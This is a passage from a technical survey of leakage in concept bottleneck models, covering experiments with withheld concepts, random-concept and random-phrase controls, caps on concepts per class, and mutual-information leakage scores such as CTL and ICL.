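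The sequential models use the same concept predictor as the independent models, but their errors were 0.01 to 0.08 lower, so learning from the concept predictor's scores helps the label predictor. Joint training caused much more of the leakage on the x-rays, but some leakage remained even when the concept predictor was trained without the label.

### Withholding one concept of three

Nobody can calculate the best possible prediction from one concept on x-rays, so the oracle is used as a substitute. Mahinpei and colleagues also built an artificial task in which counting gives the limit exactly. They drew three coordinates, x, y and z, for each data point independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The network sees seven features computed from the coordinates, such as x + sin x and the sum of the three squares. The three concepts state whether x, y and z are positive, and the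 label is "yes" if at least two of them are. They used 2,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing.

Suppose the model gets only the concepts for x and y. In a quarter of cases both are positive and the label is certainly "yes". In another quarter both are negative and the label is certainly "no". In the remaining half they disagree, so the label depends entirely on z, and a predictor without z has to guess. The highest possible accuracy is

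1/4 + 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 75%.

Mahinpei and colleagues mostly report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Half of the "yes" examples and half of the "no" examples fall in the uncertain group, so a quarter of all such pairs are ties and the predictor ranks the rest correctly. The highest possible AUC is

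3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 0.875.

A network that they trained on the two true concepts reached exactly these values. (Their appendix puts the maximum accuracy at about 83%, but this looks like a slip, since the count above and their own trained network agree on 75%.)

A jointly trained CBM with two units, one for x and one for y, reached an AUC of 0.999. Its accuracy was above 90% for every concept weight λ up to 0.1 and fell markedly only when λ was large. Information about z was evidently passing through the units meant for x and y.

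To locate it, Mahinpei and colleagues tried to predict each concept from each unit. The next table gives the AUCs at λ = 0.1, first for the x unit and then for the y unit. The three concepts are independent, so a pure unit would score close to 1 in the first column of figures and 0.5 in the other two.

| Units in the bottleneck | Predicting the unit's own concept | Predicting the other of x and y | Predicting z |
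|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 0.9999, 0.9995 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| x and y | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.74 |
| x, y and one unlabelled unit | 0.99998, 0.9997 | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.68, 0.69 |

Withholding z raised each unit's AUC for predicting z from about 0.65 to about 0.75, and made the units slightly worse at predicting their own concepts. The label AUC can still reach 0.999 because the label predictor can combine the two units, and it only needs z where x and y disagree.

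In the top row, the bottleneck had all three concepts, which completely determine the label, yet each unit still contained some information about the other two concepts. This leak was smaller than with a missing concept, and comparing task accuracy would not have detected it.

### A spare unit, and decorrelated units

Mahinpei and colleagues added a third unit with no assigned concept, hoping that joint training would encode the missing concept z there rather than in the other two units. Across repeated runs, this unit predicted z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it did not consistently encode the missing concept.

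A milder reading of these numbers is possible. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the unit then ranks the examples in reverse, and an unlabelled unit could equally well learn either direction. If the ± is a standard deviation, a spread of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 implies that the unit was often strongly related to z, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. The labelled units also became purer, with an AUC for z of 0.68 and 0.69, most of the way back to the level with a complete concept set. So in many runs the spare unit probably did take up much of the information that would otherwise have leaked into the labelled units. But nobody can know beforehand what it will contain, and in some runs it also held information about x and y.

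Another remedy is to remove the correlations between a network's internal units. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin published in 2020, inserts a layer that does this and then rotates the units so that chosen units respond to chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on a separate MNIST task, classifying whether digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. The relevant concepts are "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They aligned one unit with each of the first two concepts, gave the network no examples of the third, and left the other six units free.

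In most runs, only one of the two aligned units detected its concept well, so Mahinpei and colleagues examined a run in which both did, with AUCs above 0.9. This run also passed the method's other two purity checks. They then trained a small network to predict the concepts from one unit at a time. It predicted each of the three concepts from any of the eight units with more than 95% accuracy.

This is possible for two reasons. First, removing correlation removes only linear dependence. If u is distributed symmetrically around zero, for example, u and u² are uncorrelated, even though u determines u² exactly. Second, each "unit" in this network is a whole map of activations across the image, but the purity checks reduce the map to a single number and so miss the rest of the information in it.

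The test shows that the maps contained the other concepts, but not that the classifier used them. In this network the final layer received only one pooled number from each map. That layer's weights were still misleading. The concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the answer, but their units had weights of 0.874 and 0.056, which suggest that the first matters far more. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between units instead, at least when the concepts are independent.

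### Changing the number of concepts

These experiments deliberately withhold relevant concepts from a model. They prove that leakage can happen and that it can account for nearly all of the model's task performance, but results from an x-ray model with one concept provide little evidence about a model with a hundred well-chosen concepts. Later studies address that case more directly by comparing smaller and larger concept sets on the same images.

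*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* tests an incomplete concept set on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Eight of the concepts are categories such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". They can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt, since all three are tops. Overall, they distinguish only six groups among the ten classes, so the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is 60%. Adding three concepts about the season in which people wear an item raises this limit to 100%.

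| Model | Accuracy with 8 concepts | Accuracy with 11 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Jointly trained soft CBM | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Autoregressive CBM, hard concepts | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Stochastic CBM, hard concepts | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% |

These results follow the same pattern as the x-ray results. The soft CBM exceeded the limit by 31 percentage points when concepts were missing and fell short of it when the set was complete. Adding three concepts barely changed the soft model's performance but improved the two hard models by more than 30 points. The soft model's concept accuracy was only about two points lower, at 96.7% compared with 98.9% for the hard models, so few people checking its concepts would have noticed anything wrong.

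The same study covers two other tasks, naming birds from the 112 CUB attributes and predicting from seven facial attributes whether a person is smiling. A plain CBM did not exceed what the true concepts allow on either task. On the bird task, though, the soft CBM named 73.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.0% and 70.6% for the hard models, even though its concept accuracy was 80.9%, compared with their 94.2% and 90.3%. A model that relied only on the attributes would be unlikely to name more birds correctly while getting more attributes wrong. The models differ in other ways too, so the results hint at leakage but don't measure it.

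Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets. They withheld z from a version of the three-coordinate task, kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, and kept 10 of 18 features in a set of skin lesion images used to distinguish benign from malignant lesions. A predictor trained on true concepts was almost always right with the complete concept sets, but its accuracy dropped to between 66% and 84% with the reduced sets. The CBMs' accuracy stayed about the same at low λ but fell at high λ, as it should when a model lacks concepts it needs.

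A finer version of the comparison adds concepts one by one. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, take a trained model and sort its concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each number ℓ, they train one linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ concept scores. The gap at ℓ is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's. Their leakage score adds up the positive gaps and divides by the room for improvement that the true concepts leave:

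leakage = Σ max(gap at ℓ, 0) / Σ (1 − F1 of the true concepts at ℓ),

where both sums run over every ℓ from 1 to the full number of concepts. A score of 0 means that the learned concepts never beat the true ones, and a score of 1 means that they always close the whole distance to perfect prediction.

For standard CBMs, the leakage score was 0.41 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model predicts each person's recorded gender from 39 facial attributes. It was 0.18 on computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and 0.10 on the birds with 112. The number of concepts alone doesn't determine leakage, since the score was more than twice as high on CelebA as on the generated scenes, which have almost the same number of concepts. Leakage also varied between concepts within a model. On CelebA, the concept scores for "big lips" and "bald" appeared to account for most of it. Even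 when the classifier had all 39 attributes, the concept scores predicted the label better than the true attributes did.

The low figure for birds is weaker evidence than it seems that rich concept sets prevent leakage. Debole and colleagues found large gaps for birds when the classifiers had only a few concepts, so those few scores already held a good deal of information about the species. As concepts are added, the true values come close to identifying the species perfectly, but the model makes errors on some photographs, so its label F1 never exceeds 0.69. The gap then becomes negative and counts as zero, no matter how much the scores leak.

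Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft CBMs in different ways with varying numbers of bird attributes and plotted their task accuracy. The models that limit leakage, such as the independent CBM, lost more accuracy as the number of attributes fell. The accuracy of concept embedding models hardly changed. According to Parisini and colleagues, earlier work had removed up to 90% of the bird attributes from such models with essentially no loss of accuracy. This stability is useful when few concept labels are available, but it means that the named concepts contribute little that the model could not get elsewhere.

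With 22 attributes, drawn from 7 of the 28 underlying properties, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent CBM classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concept units and a side channel of 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3%. Its training included an additional loss that rewards correct answers when the true concepts are supplied. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. The 26-point difference comes from information that the independent model's 22 concept scores did not supply, although in this case the designer openly added the extra path.

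Even 73.3% accuracy would not exceed the accuracy from the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues' predictor reached 83.6% from the true values of a 22-attribute subset, because all images of a species share the same attribute values and about 167 of the 200 species have a distinguishable profile. A model can therefore rely heavily on information outside its concepts and still score ten points below the true-concept accuracy, which this kind of experiment uses as the threshold for detecting leakage.

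## Tests with random concepts and random words

Another control works for any concept set, even one that fully determines the label. Researchers replace the named concepts with meaningless ones, retrain the model in the same way and compare task accuracy. If accuracy barely falls, the model did not need meaningful concepts to reach it.

### Random concepts on handwritten digits

After their parity experiment with the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the test with meaningless concepts. They used 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to tell odd from even. To make each concept, they drew a random coefficient between 0 and 1 for each of the 784 pixels, added up the pixel values weighted by these coefficients, and picked a random threshold within the range of the sums. The concept counts as present in every image whose sum is below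 the threshold. Each concept is therefore a random hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space of possible images in two.

They trained CBMs sequentially on these concepts. For comparison, they trained a label predictor on the concepts' true values of 0 and 1. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | True values (hard) | Concept scores (soft) | Difference in points |
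|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

The difference between the columns reflects leakage, and it grew with every increase in the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, the soft model came within seven points of the 99% reached by a network that used the pixels directly.

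In the hard column, ten meaningless yes-or-no answers were enough for 73% accuracy. This isn't leakage under the usual definitions, since the information is in the true values, but it shows that good accuracy with hard concepts doesn't prove the concepts are meaningful either. The way the researchers chose the concepts probably helped. All the coefficients are positive, so each concept roughly records whether an image contains a lot of ink or a little. Zeros and sixes tend to contain more ink than ones and sevens, so the amount of ink is a clue to parity. This would also explain why accuracy in the hard column levels off at 78%, since further thresholds on nearly the same quantity add little information.

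### Phrases as concepts

The control became more important when researchers began to build CBMs on image-text models such as CLIP. These models have one encoder for images and another for text, and each outputs a vector of d numbers, called an embedding. Training on images and their captions places an image's embedding close to the embedding of text that describes it. In such a CBM, each concept is a phrase, and its score is the cosine similarity between the phrase's embedding and the image's. This is the dot product of the two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. A linear layer then predicts the label from the scores.

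This removes the need for concept labels, and a language model can write the phrases. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class in a photo. The answers for birds included "distinctive white throat".

The usual definitions of leakage require comparing the scores with true values, but without concept labels nobody knows the true value of "distinctive white throat" for a given photograph. Researchers can, however, easily replace the phrases with nonsense. Yan and colleagues did this by making each concept out of one to five random English words. They compared these phrases with GPT-3's on eight datasets, including the CUB birds and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes.

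| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 phrases | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 2.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Car models | 5.1% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.8% | 8.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

With 512 phrases, descriptions scored less than three points higher than random words on every dataset in the table. The three remaining datasets had fewer phrases available. The largest difference on these was 2.4 points, and random words did very slightly better on photographs of food.

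With four phrases, the descriptions did much better, but some of that advantage probably comes from how the researchers chose them. Their method uses the class labels to search GPT-3's list for the most useful phrases. On the birds, eight phrases found by the search gave 31.7% accuracy, while eight drawn from the list at random gave only 7.0%, less than the 13.0% in the table for four phrases.

### Why random directions are enough

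Yan and colleagues suspected that random phrases work because their embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so that the image's similarities to them together preserve the whole image embedding. Let z be the image embedding, and let t₁ to tₖ be the embeddings of k phrases. Apart from the scaling to length 1, the similarity score of phrase i is the dot product tᵢ·z.

1. Suppose a linear classifier can separate two classes using the image embedding directly, by checking whether w·z + b is positive.
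2. The label predictor in the CBM receives only the scores. With weights v₁ to vₖ, it computes v₁(t₁·z) + … + vₖ(tₖ·z), which equals (v₁t₁ + … + vₖtₖ)·z.
3. It can therefore copy the direct classifier exactly if some weighted sum of the phrase embeddings equals w.
4. If d of the phrase embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, their weighted sums can produce any vector of d numbers, including w. Random directions are almost certain to be independent.

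So d random phrases preserve every linear boundary between classes, whatever the phrases mean.

In a constructed two-dimensional example, two cats have the embeddings (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two dogs have (1, 2) and (3, 4). An animal is a cat if its first number is larger than its second. Two nonsense phrases, A and B, have the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 1). The scores are plain dot products, to keep the numbers whole.

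| Animal | Image embedding | Score for A | Score for B | 0.6 × B − 0.8 × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Cat | (4, 3) | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Dog | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Dog | (3, 4) | 11 | 13 | −1 |

No single threshold on the score for A separates the cats from the dogs, because the animals in order of that score are cat, dog, cat, dog. No threshold on the score for B separates them either. But the weighted sum in the last column equals the first embedding number minus the second, which is the original rule, and a third phrase would add no information.

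The example also shows why the phrases should differ. If B were (1, 2.1), almost the same direction as A, the weights would have to be 31 for A and −30 for B. Large opposing weights are hard to learn and sensitive to small errors. Yan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made every concept a few colours followed by "wings". With many concepts, these phrases did worse than random words, because their embeddings are too alike to preserve the whole image embedding. With few, they did better, since wing colour is relevant to birds.

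Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with fewer than d concepts. They replaced the phrase embeddings with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and asked how closely a linear predictor on k such scores can match a linear function w·z + b of the embedding. If the predictor uses the best possible weights, the expected squared error is at most

λmax (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

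Here λmax is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most (unrelated to the concept weight λ), and ‖w‖ is the length of w. With 512-dimensional embeddings, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 400 reduce it to 22% of its starting value.

Accuracy can recover sooner than this, because a classifier only has to rank the right class highest, not reproduce the exact values. On the birds, Yan and colleagues lost little accuracy when they went from 512 random phrases to 256, but accuracy fell sharply with 64.

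### Limiting how many concepts each class can use

A large number of concepts can let the whole embedding through, so an obvious response is to use fewer. Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. They recommend a cap of five, which is few enough for a person to check. Their model, VLG-CBM, also uses an object detector to look for what each phrase describes in the training images, and discards phrases for which it finds no match.

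The next table gives accuracies at an NEC of five. The random layer replaces the concepts with untrained random weights. Label-free CBM and LaBo are earlier systems that use phrases written by a language model.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
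| Yan and colleagues' method | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

With the cap in place, meaningful concepts clearly do better than random ones with every method except Yan and colleagues'. That method connects every concept to every class, so under the cap all 200 bird species share the same five phrases. The other models can use a different five for each species.

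For the same reason, the cap is looser than it sounds, since 200 species with five units each could use nearly all of the 512 units in the random layer for the birds. Srivastava and colleagues also ran a version of the test that replaced CLIP with a ResNet-18 trained on these bird species. The random layer then reached 68.9% with five units per species, compared with 53.5% for the label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM, probably because this network's embedding already separates the species so well that a handful of random directions is enough to recognise each one. How much the cap limits leakage therefore depends on the underlying network.

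The cap does make short explanations more faithful to the model. People often explain a CBM's prediction by listing the five concepts that contributed most. Srivastava and colleagues tested such explanations on the birds by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species. The prediction changed for 49% of the images with the label-free CBM, 81% with LaBo and 98% with Yan and colleagues' method, all trained without a cap. With VLG-CBM, which was trained with one, the prediction changed for 0.12%.

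### Dividing the concepts over a tree

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) limits each prediction by arranging the classes in a decision tree. On CIFAR-10, the top node separates animals from vehicles, and later nodes separate smaller groups. Each internal node has its own phrases, so classifying a cat depends mainly on the phrases along the path to "cat".

They state a proposition about how many random concepts each design needs. They assume that a linear classifier can separate all the classes in the d-dimensional image embedding, and that the concept vectors are independent random directions. A flat bottleneck, in which every class can use every concept, very probably keeps the classes separable once it has on the order of d concepts. In a tree with m internal nodes that divide the concepts between them, each node needs on the order of d concepts, so the tree needs on the order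 of m times d in total.

Wang and Paschke explain this informally but do not prove it. The claim about flat bottlenecks follows from the argument above. The claim that a tree node needs about d concepts is less secure, because the argument shows only that d are enough. A node that separates two or three groups may need far fewer.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used random phrases, a 512-dimensional embedding and a tree with four internal nodes. A linear classifier applied directly to the embedding reached 94.6% accuracy.

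| Random phrases in total | Flat CBM | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 16 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

The flat model reached 90% accuracy with an eighth as many phrases as the embedding has dimensions, so this task requires far fewer than d phrases. But the factor of m is fairly accurate. The tree and the flat model had similar accuracy when each of the tree's four nodes got as many phrases as the whole flat model. For example, a tree with 64 phrases per node reached 88.9%, and a flat model with 64 phrases reached 89.7%. The tree therefore makes random concepts less efficient, but enough of them can still give high accuracy.

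### Linear layers and how to break them up

In many of these models, the steps from embedding to concept scores and from scores to label are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a single linear step. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, conclude that such a model can bypass its concepts entirely. Their linear CBMs exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes whether the concepts were random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law. The conclusion is right when there are many concepts, but too strong in general. With fewer concepts than embedding dimensions, or with a cap on the weights, the combined step can't represent every linear function, which is why small sets of random concepts do badly.

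Their remedy is to compute the concept scores with a small non-linear network trained to imitate an image-text model's similarities. With this change, accuracy on the same 100 classes was about 85% with relevant concepts and around 60% with irrelevant ones. Non-linearity therefore makes meaningless concepts less useful, but 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Random concepts also worked well in the digit experiment, where the concept predictors were non-linear too.

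Tapli and colleagues also offer a way to detect irrelevant concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them into proportions, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. The maximum is 4.61, reached when all 100 proportions are equal. On ImageNet photographs, entropy averaged 4.57 for random strings, 4.50 for Roman law terms and 3.66 for relevant phrases. On the bird images, it averaged 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms, so the measure separates relevant from irrelevant concepts less clearly there.

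### When the meaning of the concepts matters

Whether descriptions beat random words in a flat CBM depends on the task and the number of phrases. Wang and Paschke compared random phrases with LaBo's, using a 512-dimensional embedding throughout.

| Dataset | Number of phrases | Random phrases | LaBo's phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% |
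| CUB birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% |

On ImageNet, where the phrases outnumber the dimensions, whether the phrases were meaningful made no measurable difference to accuracy, and a linear classifier with no concepts did equally well at 73.0%. On the birds, using descriptions raised accuracy by 13 points. Yan and colleagues found a gap of only three points on the same birds with the same version of CLIP, but they used 512 phrases and trained the final layer for up to 5,000 passes through the data, while Wang and Paschke used 400 phrases and at most 200 passes. Both differences probably matter, because good weights exist according to the geometric argument, but a short training run may not find them.

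High accuracy with many concepts is therefore not evidence that the accuracy depends on their meaning. Equal accuracy with random words also does not prove that a model ignores the meaning of real phrases, because the control compares two separately trained models, and many different sets of weights can give the same accuracy. A model with 1,000 real phrases might recognise zebras by "black and white stripes", even though another model can recognise them from 1,000 nonsense phrases.

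The phrases behind individual predictions give more direct but mixed evidence. Wang and Paschke found that the most active concepts in a flat CBM's prediction for a picture of a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". Their tree does not use vehicle phrases for animals, but it has similar faults on a smaller scale. It correctly recognised a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, but one of the most active phrases along the way was "child-sized cleaning tool".

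## Measuring leakage in bits

Accuracy comparisons usually give one figure for the whole model, so they do little to identify which concepts leak. Mutual information measures leakage more directly. Researchers can estimate it for each concept in a trained model, and it can reveal a leak even when the model's accuracy looks ordinary.

### A score for the label and a score for other concepts

Parisini and colleagues define two such scores, which they used in their comparisons of concept weights and concept sets. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a concept score reveals about the label than the true concept does. For a concept with true value Cᵢ and score Ĉᵢ, and a label Y,

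CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

H(Y) is the label's entropy, the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the concepts. Dividing the excess by H(Y) turns it into a share between 0 and 1. A negative difference means the model has learned the concept badly, so the formula sets negative differences to 0. This prevents one badly learned concept from cancelling out a leak in another when the scores are averaged over the model.

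As a constructed example, take a model that decides whether patients need treatment, where half of them do. One of its concepts is present in half of the patients and has nothing to do with treatment. The concept predictor outputs 0.97 or 0.92 when the concept is present, and 0.08 or 0.03 when it is absent. In each case, the higher of the two values goes with "treat" and the lower with "don't treat" for 90% of patients. Concept accuracy is 100%, but anyone who knows the pattern can also name the right label 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains about the label is

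−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

The label has 1 bit of uncertainty before the score is known and 0.469 bits after, so the score carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the label. The true concept carries none, so the CTL is 0.531.

The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) compares the information that two concept scores share with the information that the two true concepts share:

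ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Subtracting the second term accounts for real overlap between concepts, since birds with one kind of beak may also tend to have one kind of foot. A model's overall ICL is the average over all pairs of concepts, and its overall CTL is the average over all concepts.

The ICL compares two scores, whereas the earlier definition of inter-concept leakage compares a score with the true value of another concept, so the two can give different results. Suppose that two balanced concepts and a balanced label are mutually independent, and that each score encodes its own concept and the label. Each score then has 2 bits of entropy, and the two scores share 1 bit, the label. The ICL is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5, although neither score contains any information about the other concept. A label leak can therefore raise both the CTL and the ICL.

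The ICL is also unreliable when the scores are continuous, because the standard entropy formula for continuous quantities can give zero or a negative number. For example, a score spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1 has an entropy of −3.3 bits. The ICL is only guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 if the scores take a finite number of values. The CTL avoids this problem for classification tasks because it divides by the entropy of the label.

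Both scores also have to be estimated from a sample of images. Parisini and colleagues use a 2004 method by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. It treats each image as a point with the two quantities as its coordinates, and finds the distance from each point to its third-nearest neighbour. It then counts how many points lie within that distance along each axis separately. If the quantities are unrelated, the counts are high because many points are close along one axis but far away along the other. The counts fall as the quantities become more closely related, and a formula converts them into mutual information.

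### Checking the scores against corrected concepts

Parisini and colleagues tested whether the leakage scores measure something that matters by comparing them with the effect of correcting every concept. They trained a label predictor on the true concepts and recorded its accuracy. Then they replaced all the concept scores in the CBM they were testing with the true values and recorded the accuracy of its own label predictor. The intervention score is the first accuracy minus the second. A score of zero means that the CBM's label predictor is as accurate on true concepts as one trained on them. A high score means that the CBM's label predictor depends on other information in the concept scores.

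They first looked for pairs of models that had nearly the same accuracy but different intervention scores. The three tasks were a version of the three-coordinate task, one using images of simple shapes in various positions (dSprites), and one using images of coloured objects (Shapes3D).

| Task | Models | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coordinates | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
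| | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Shapes3D | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both Shapes3D models predicted every concept and label correctly, to the precision reported, but one lost two thirds of its accuracy when given the true concepts instead of its own scores. In all three pairs, the CTL and ICL correctly identified the model that leaked more. They also showed that some concepts can leak about equally in both models while others leak much more in one.

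Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had proposed two measures of concept purity in 2023. For the oracle impurity score, they train a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true value of one from the score of the other. They then compare its AUC with the AUC of a network that is given the other concept's true value instead of its score. The niche impurity score makes similar predictions from groups of concept scores, to detect information about a concept that is spread over several others. Neither score measures information about the label directly. Parisini and colleagues also found that the oracle score varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model, because it requires training new networks each time. The niche score was high even for models with hard concepts, and tended to fall as leakage rose. Parisini and colleagues were proposing a replacement for these scores,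 though they tested them using the original code with its default settings.

Parisini and colleagues also tested the measures on models with hard concepts, which they assume cannot leak. The CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero for these models on any dataset, but the oracle score was clearly above zero on every dataset, and about as high as for models with substantial leakage. The assumption is nearly right for their models, which they trained independently, but a hard concept can still carry extra information if the concept predictor's mistakes depend on the label.

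The broadest test covered at least 60 trained models on each of eight datasets. The models passed on either probabilities or logits, and their concept weights varied widely. The next table shows how strongly each leakage measure correlated with the intervention score, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coordinates, weakly correlated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
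| Three coordinates, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL did better than the oracle score on every dataset, and its correlation was always statistically significant, though only barely so for the strongly correlated coordinates. The ICL did slightly worse than the oracle score on three of the eight datasets, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform it.

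A correlation of 0.84 means that the CTL accounts for about 70% of the variation in the intervention score. For the skin lesions, the most realistic medical task in the set, the figure is only 24%. The models differed mainly in λ and in whether they used logits. A low λ increases leakage and makes interventions less effective, so any quantity that varies with λ would correlate somewhat with the intervention score. The matched pairs are better evidence on this point because the two models in each pair were indistinguishable by accuracy, but there were only three pairs, and the researchers picked them for their contrast.

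### Measuring all the concepts together

Both of Parisini's scores can miss information that is spread over several concepts. In the earlier example, a model tells cats from dogs by comparing its logits for "fur" and "tail". Both logits might rise and fall together with the sharpness of the picture, with a standard deviation of 2, while fur is always 0.2 higher than tail for cats and 0.2 lower for dogs. Someone who sees only one logit could then name the right animal about 52% of the time, because the variation in sharpness hides the difference. That logit carries about 0.002 bits about the label. Subtracting one logit from the other identifies the animal every time, so together they carry a full bit. The average CTL would be close to zero even though the model leaks the entire label.

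Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring all the concepts at once. They measure the same quantity as the work on tree-based leakage inspection, I(Y;Ĉ|C), and write it as a difference between two uncertainties,

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

and estimate each one by training a classifier. One classifier predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. The average cross-entropy loss of each classifier on test data serves as an estimate of the corresponding uncertainty, and the difference between the losses is the estimated leakage.

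A real classifier's average loss is usually higher than the true uncertainty. The estimate therefore equals the true leakage, plus the first classifier's excess loss, minus the second's. Suppose the true leakage is 0.08 nats, the first classifier's excess is 0.05 and the second's is 0.15. The estimate is then 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.02 nats, even though true leakage can't be negative. The second classifier has twice as many inputs, so its excess could realistically be larger when data are scarce.

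Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled the leak themselves. They did this in four steps:

1. They drew 500 or 2,500 random features for each data point.
2. They used the first b features to set the probabilities of 50 or 200 true concepts, and drew the concepts at random from those probabilities.
3. They built the concept scores from the same b features plus a leakage term made from the remaining ones.
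4. They drew one of five labels with probabilities that depended on both the true concepts and the leakage term.

Raising b leaves fewer features for the leakage term, so the estimate should fall. The researchers tried 30 values of b with three dataset sizes, two noise levels and three kinds of classifier, and averaged five runs of each combination. The estimate fell as b rose in nearly all settings.

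The estimates followed the expected downward trend more closely with 2,500 features than with 500, and were more stable with larger datasets and less noise. They were also generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a narrow bottleneck may create more potential for leakage. But the researchers constructed the scores by formula, so no network learns a bottleneck in this simulation. The difference may instead come from how they generated the labels, or from the difficulty of learning from the 400 inputs that the second classifier receives when there are 200 concepts.

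The classifier mattered too. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the clearest downward trend and rarely produced negative estimates. A simple neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. All the classifiers needed calibration, which adjusts their confidence to match how often they are right, because overconfidence raises the loss even when the predicted labels stay the same.

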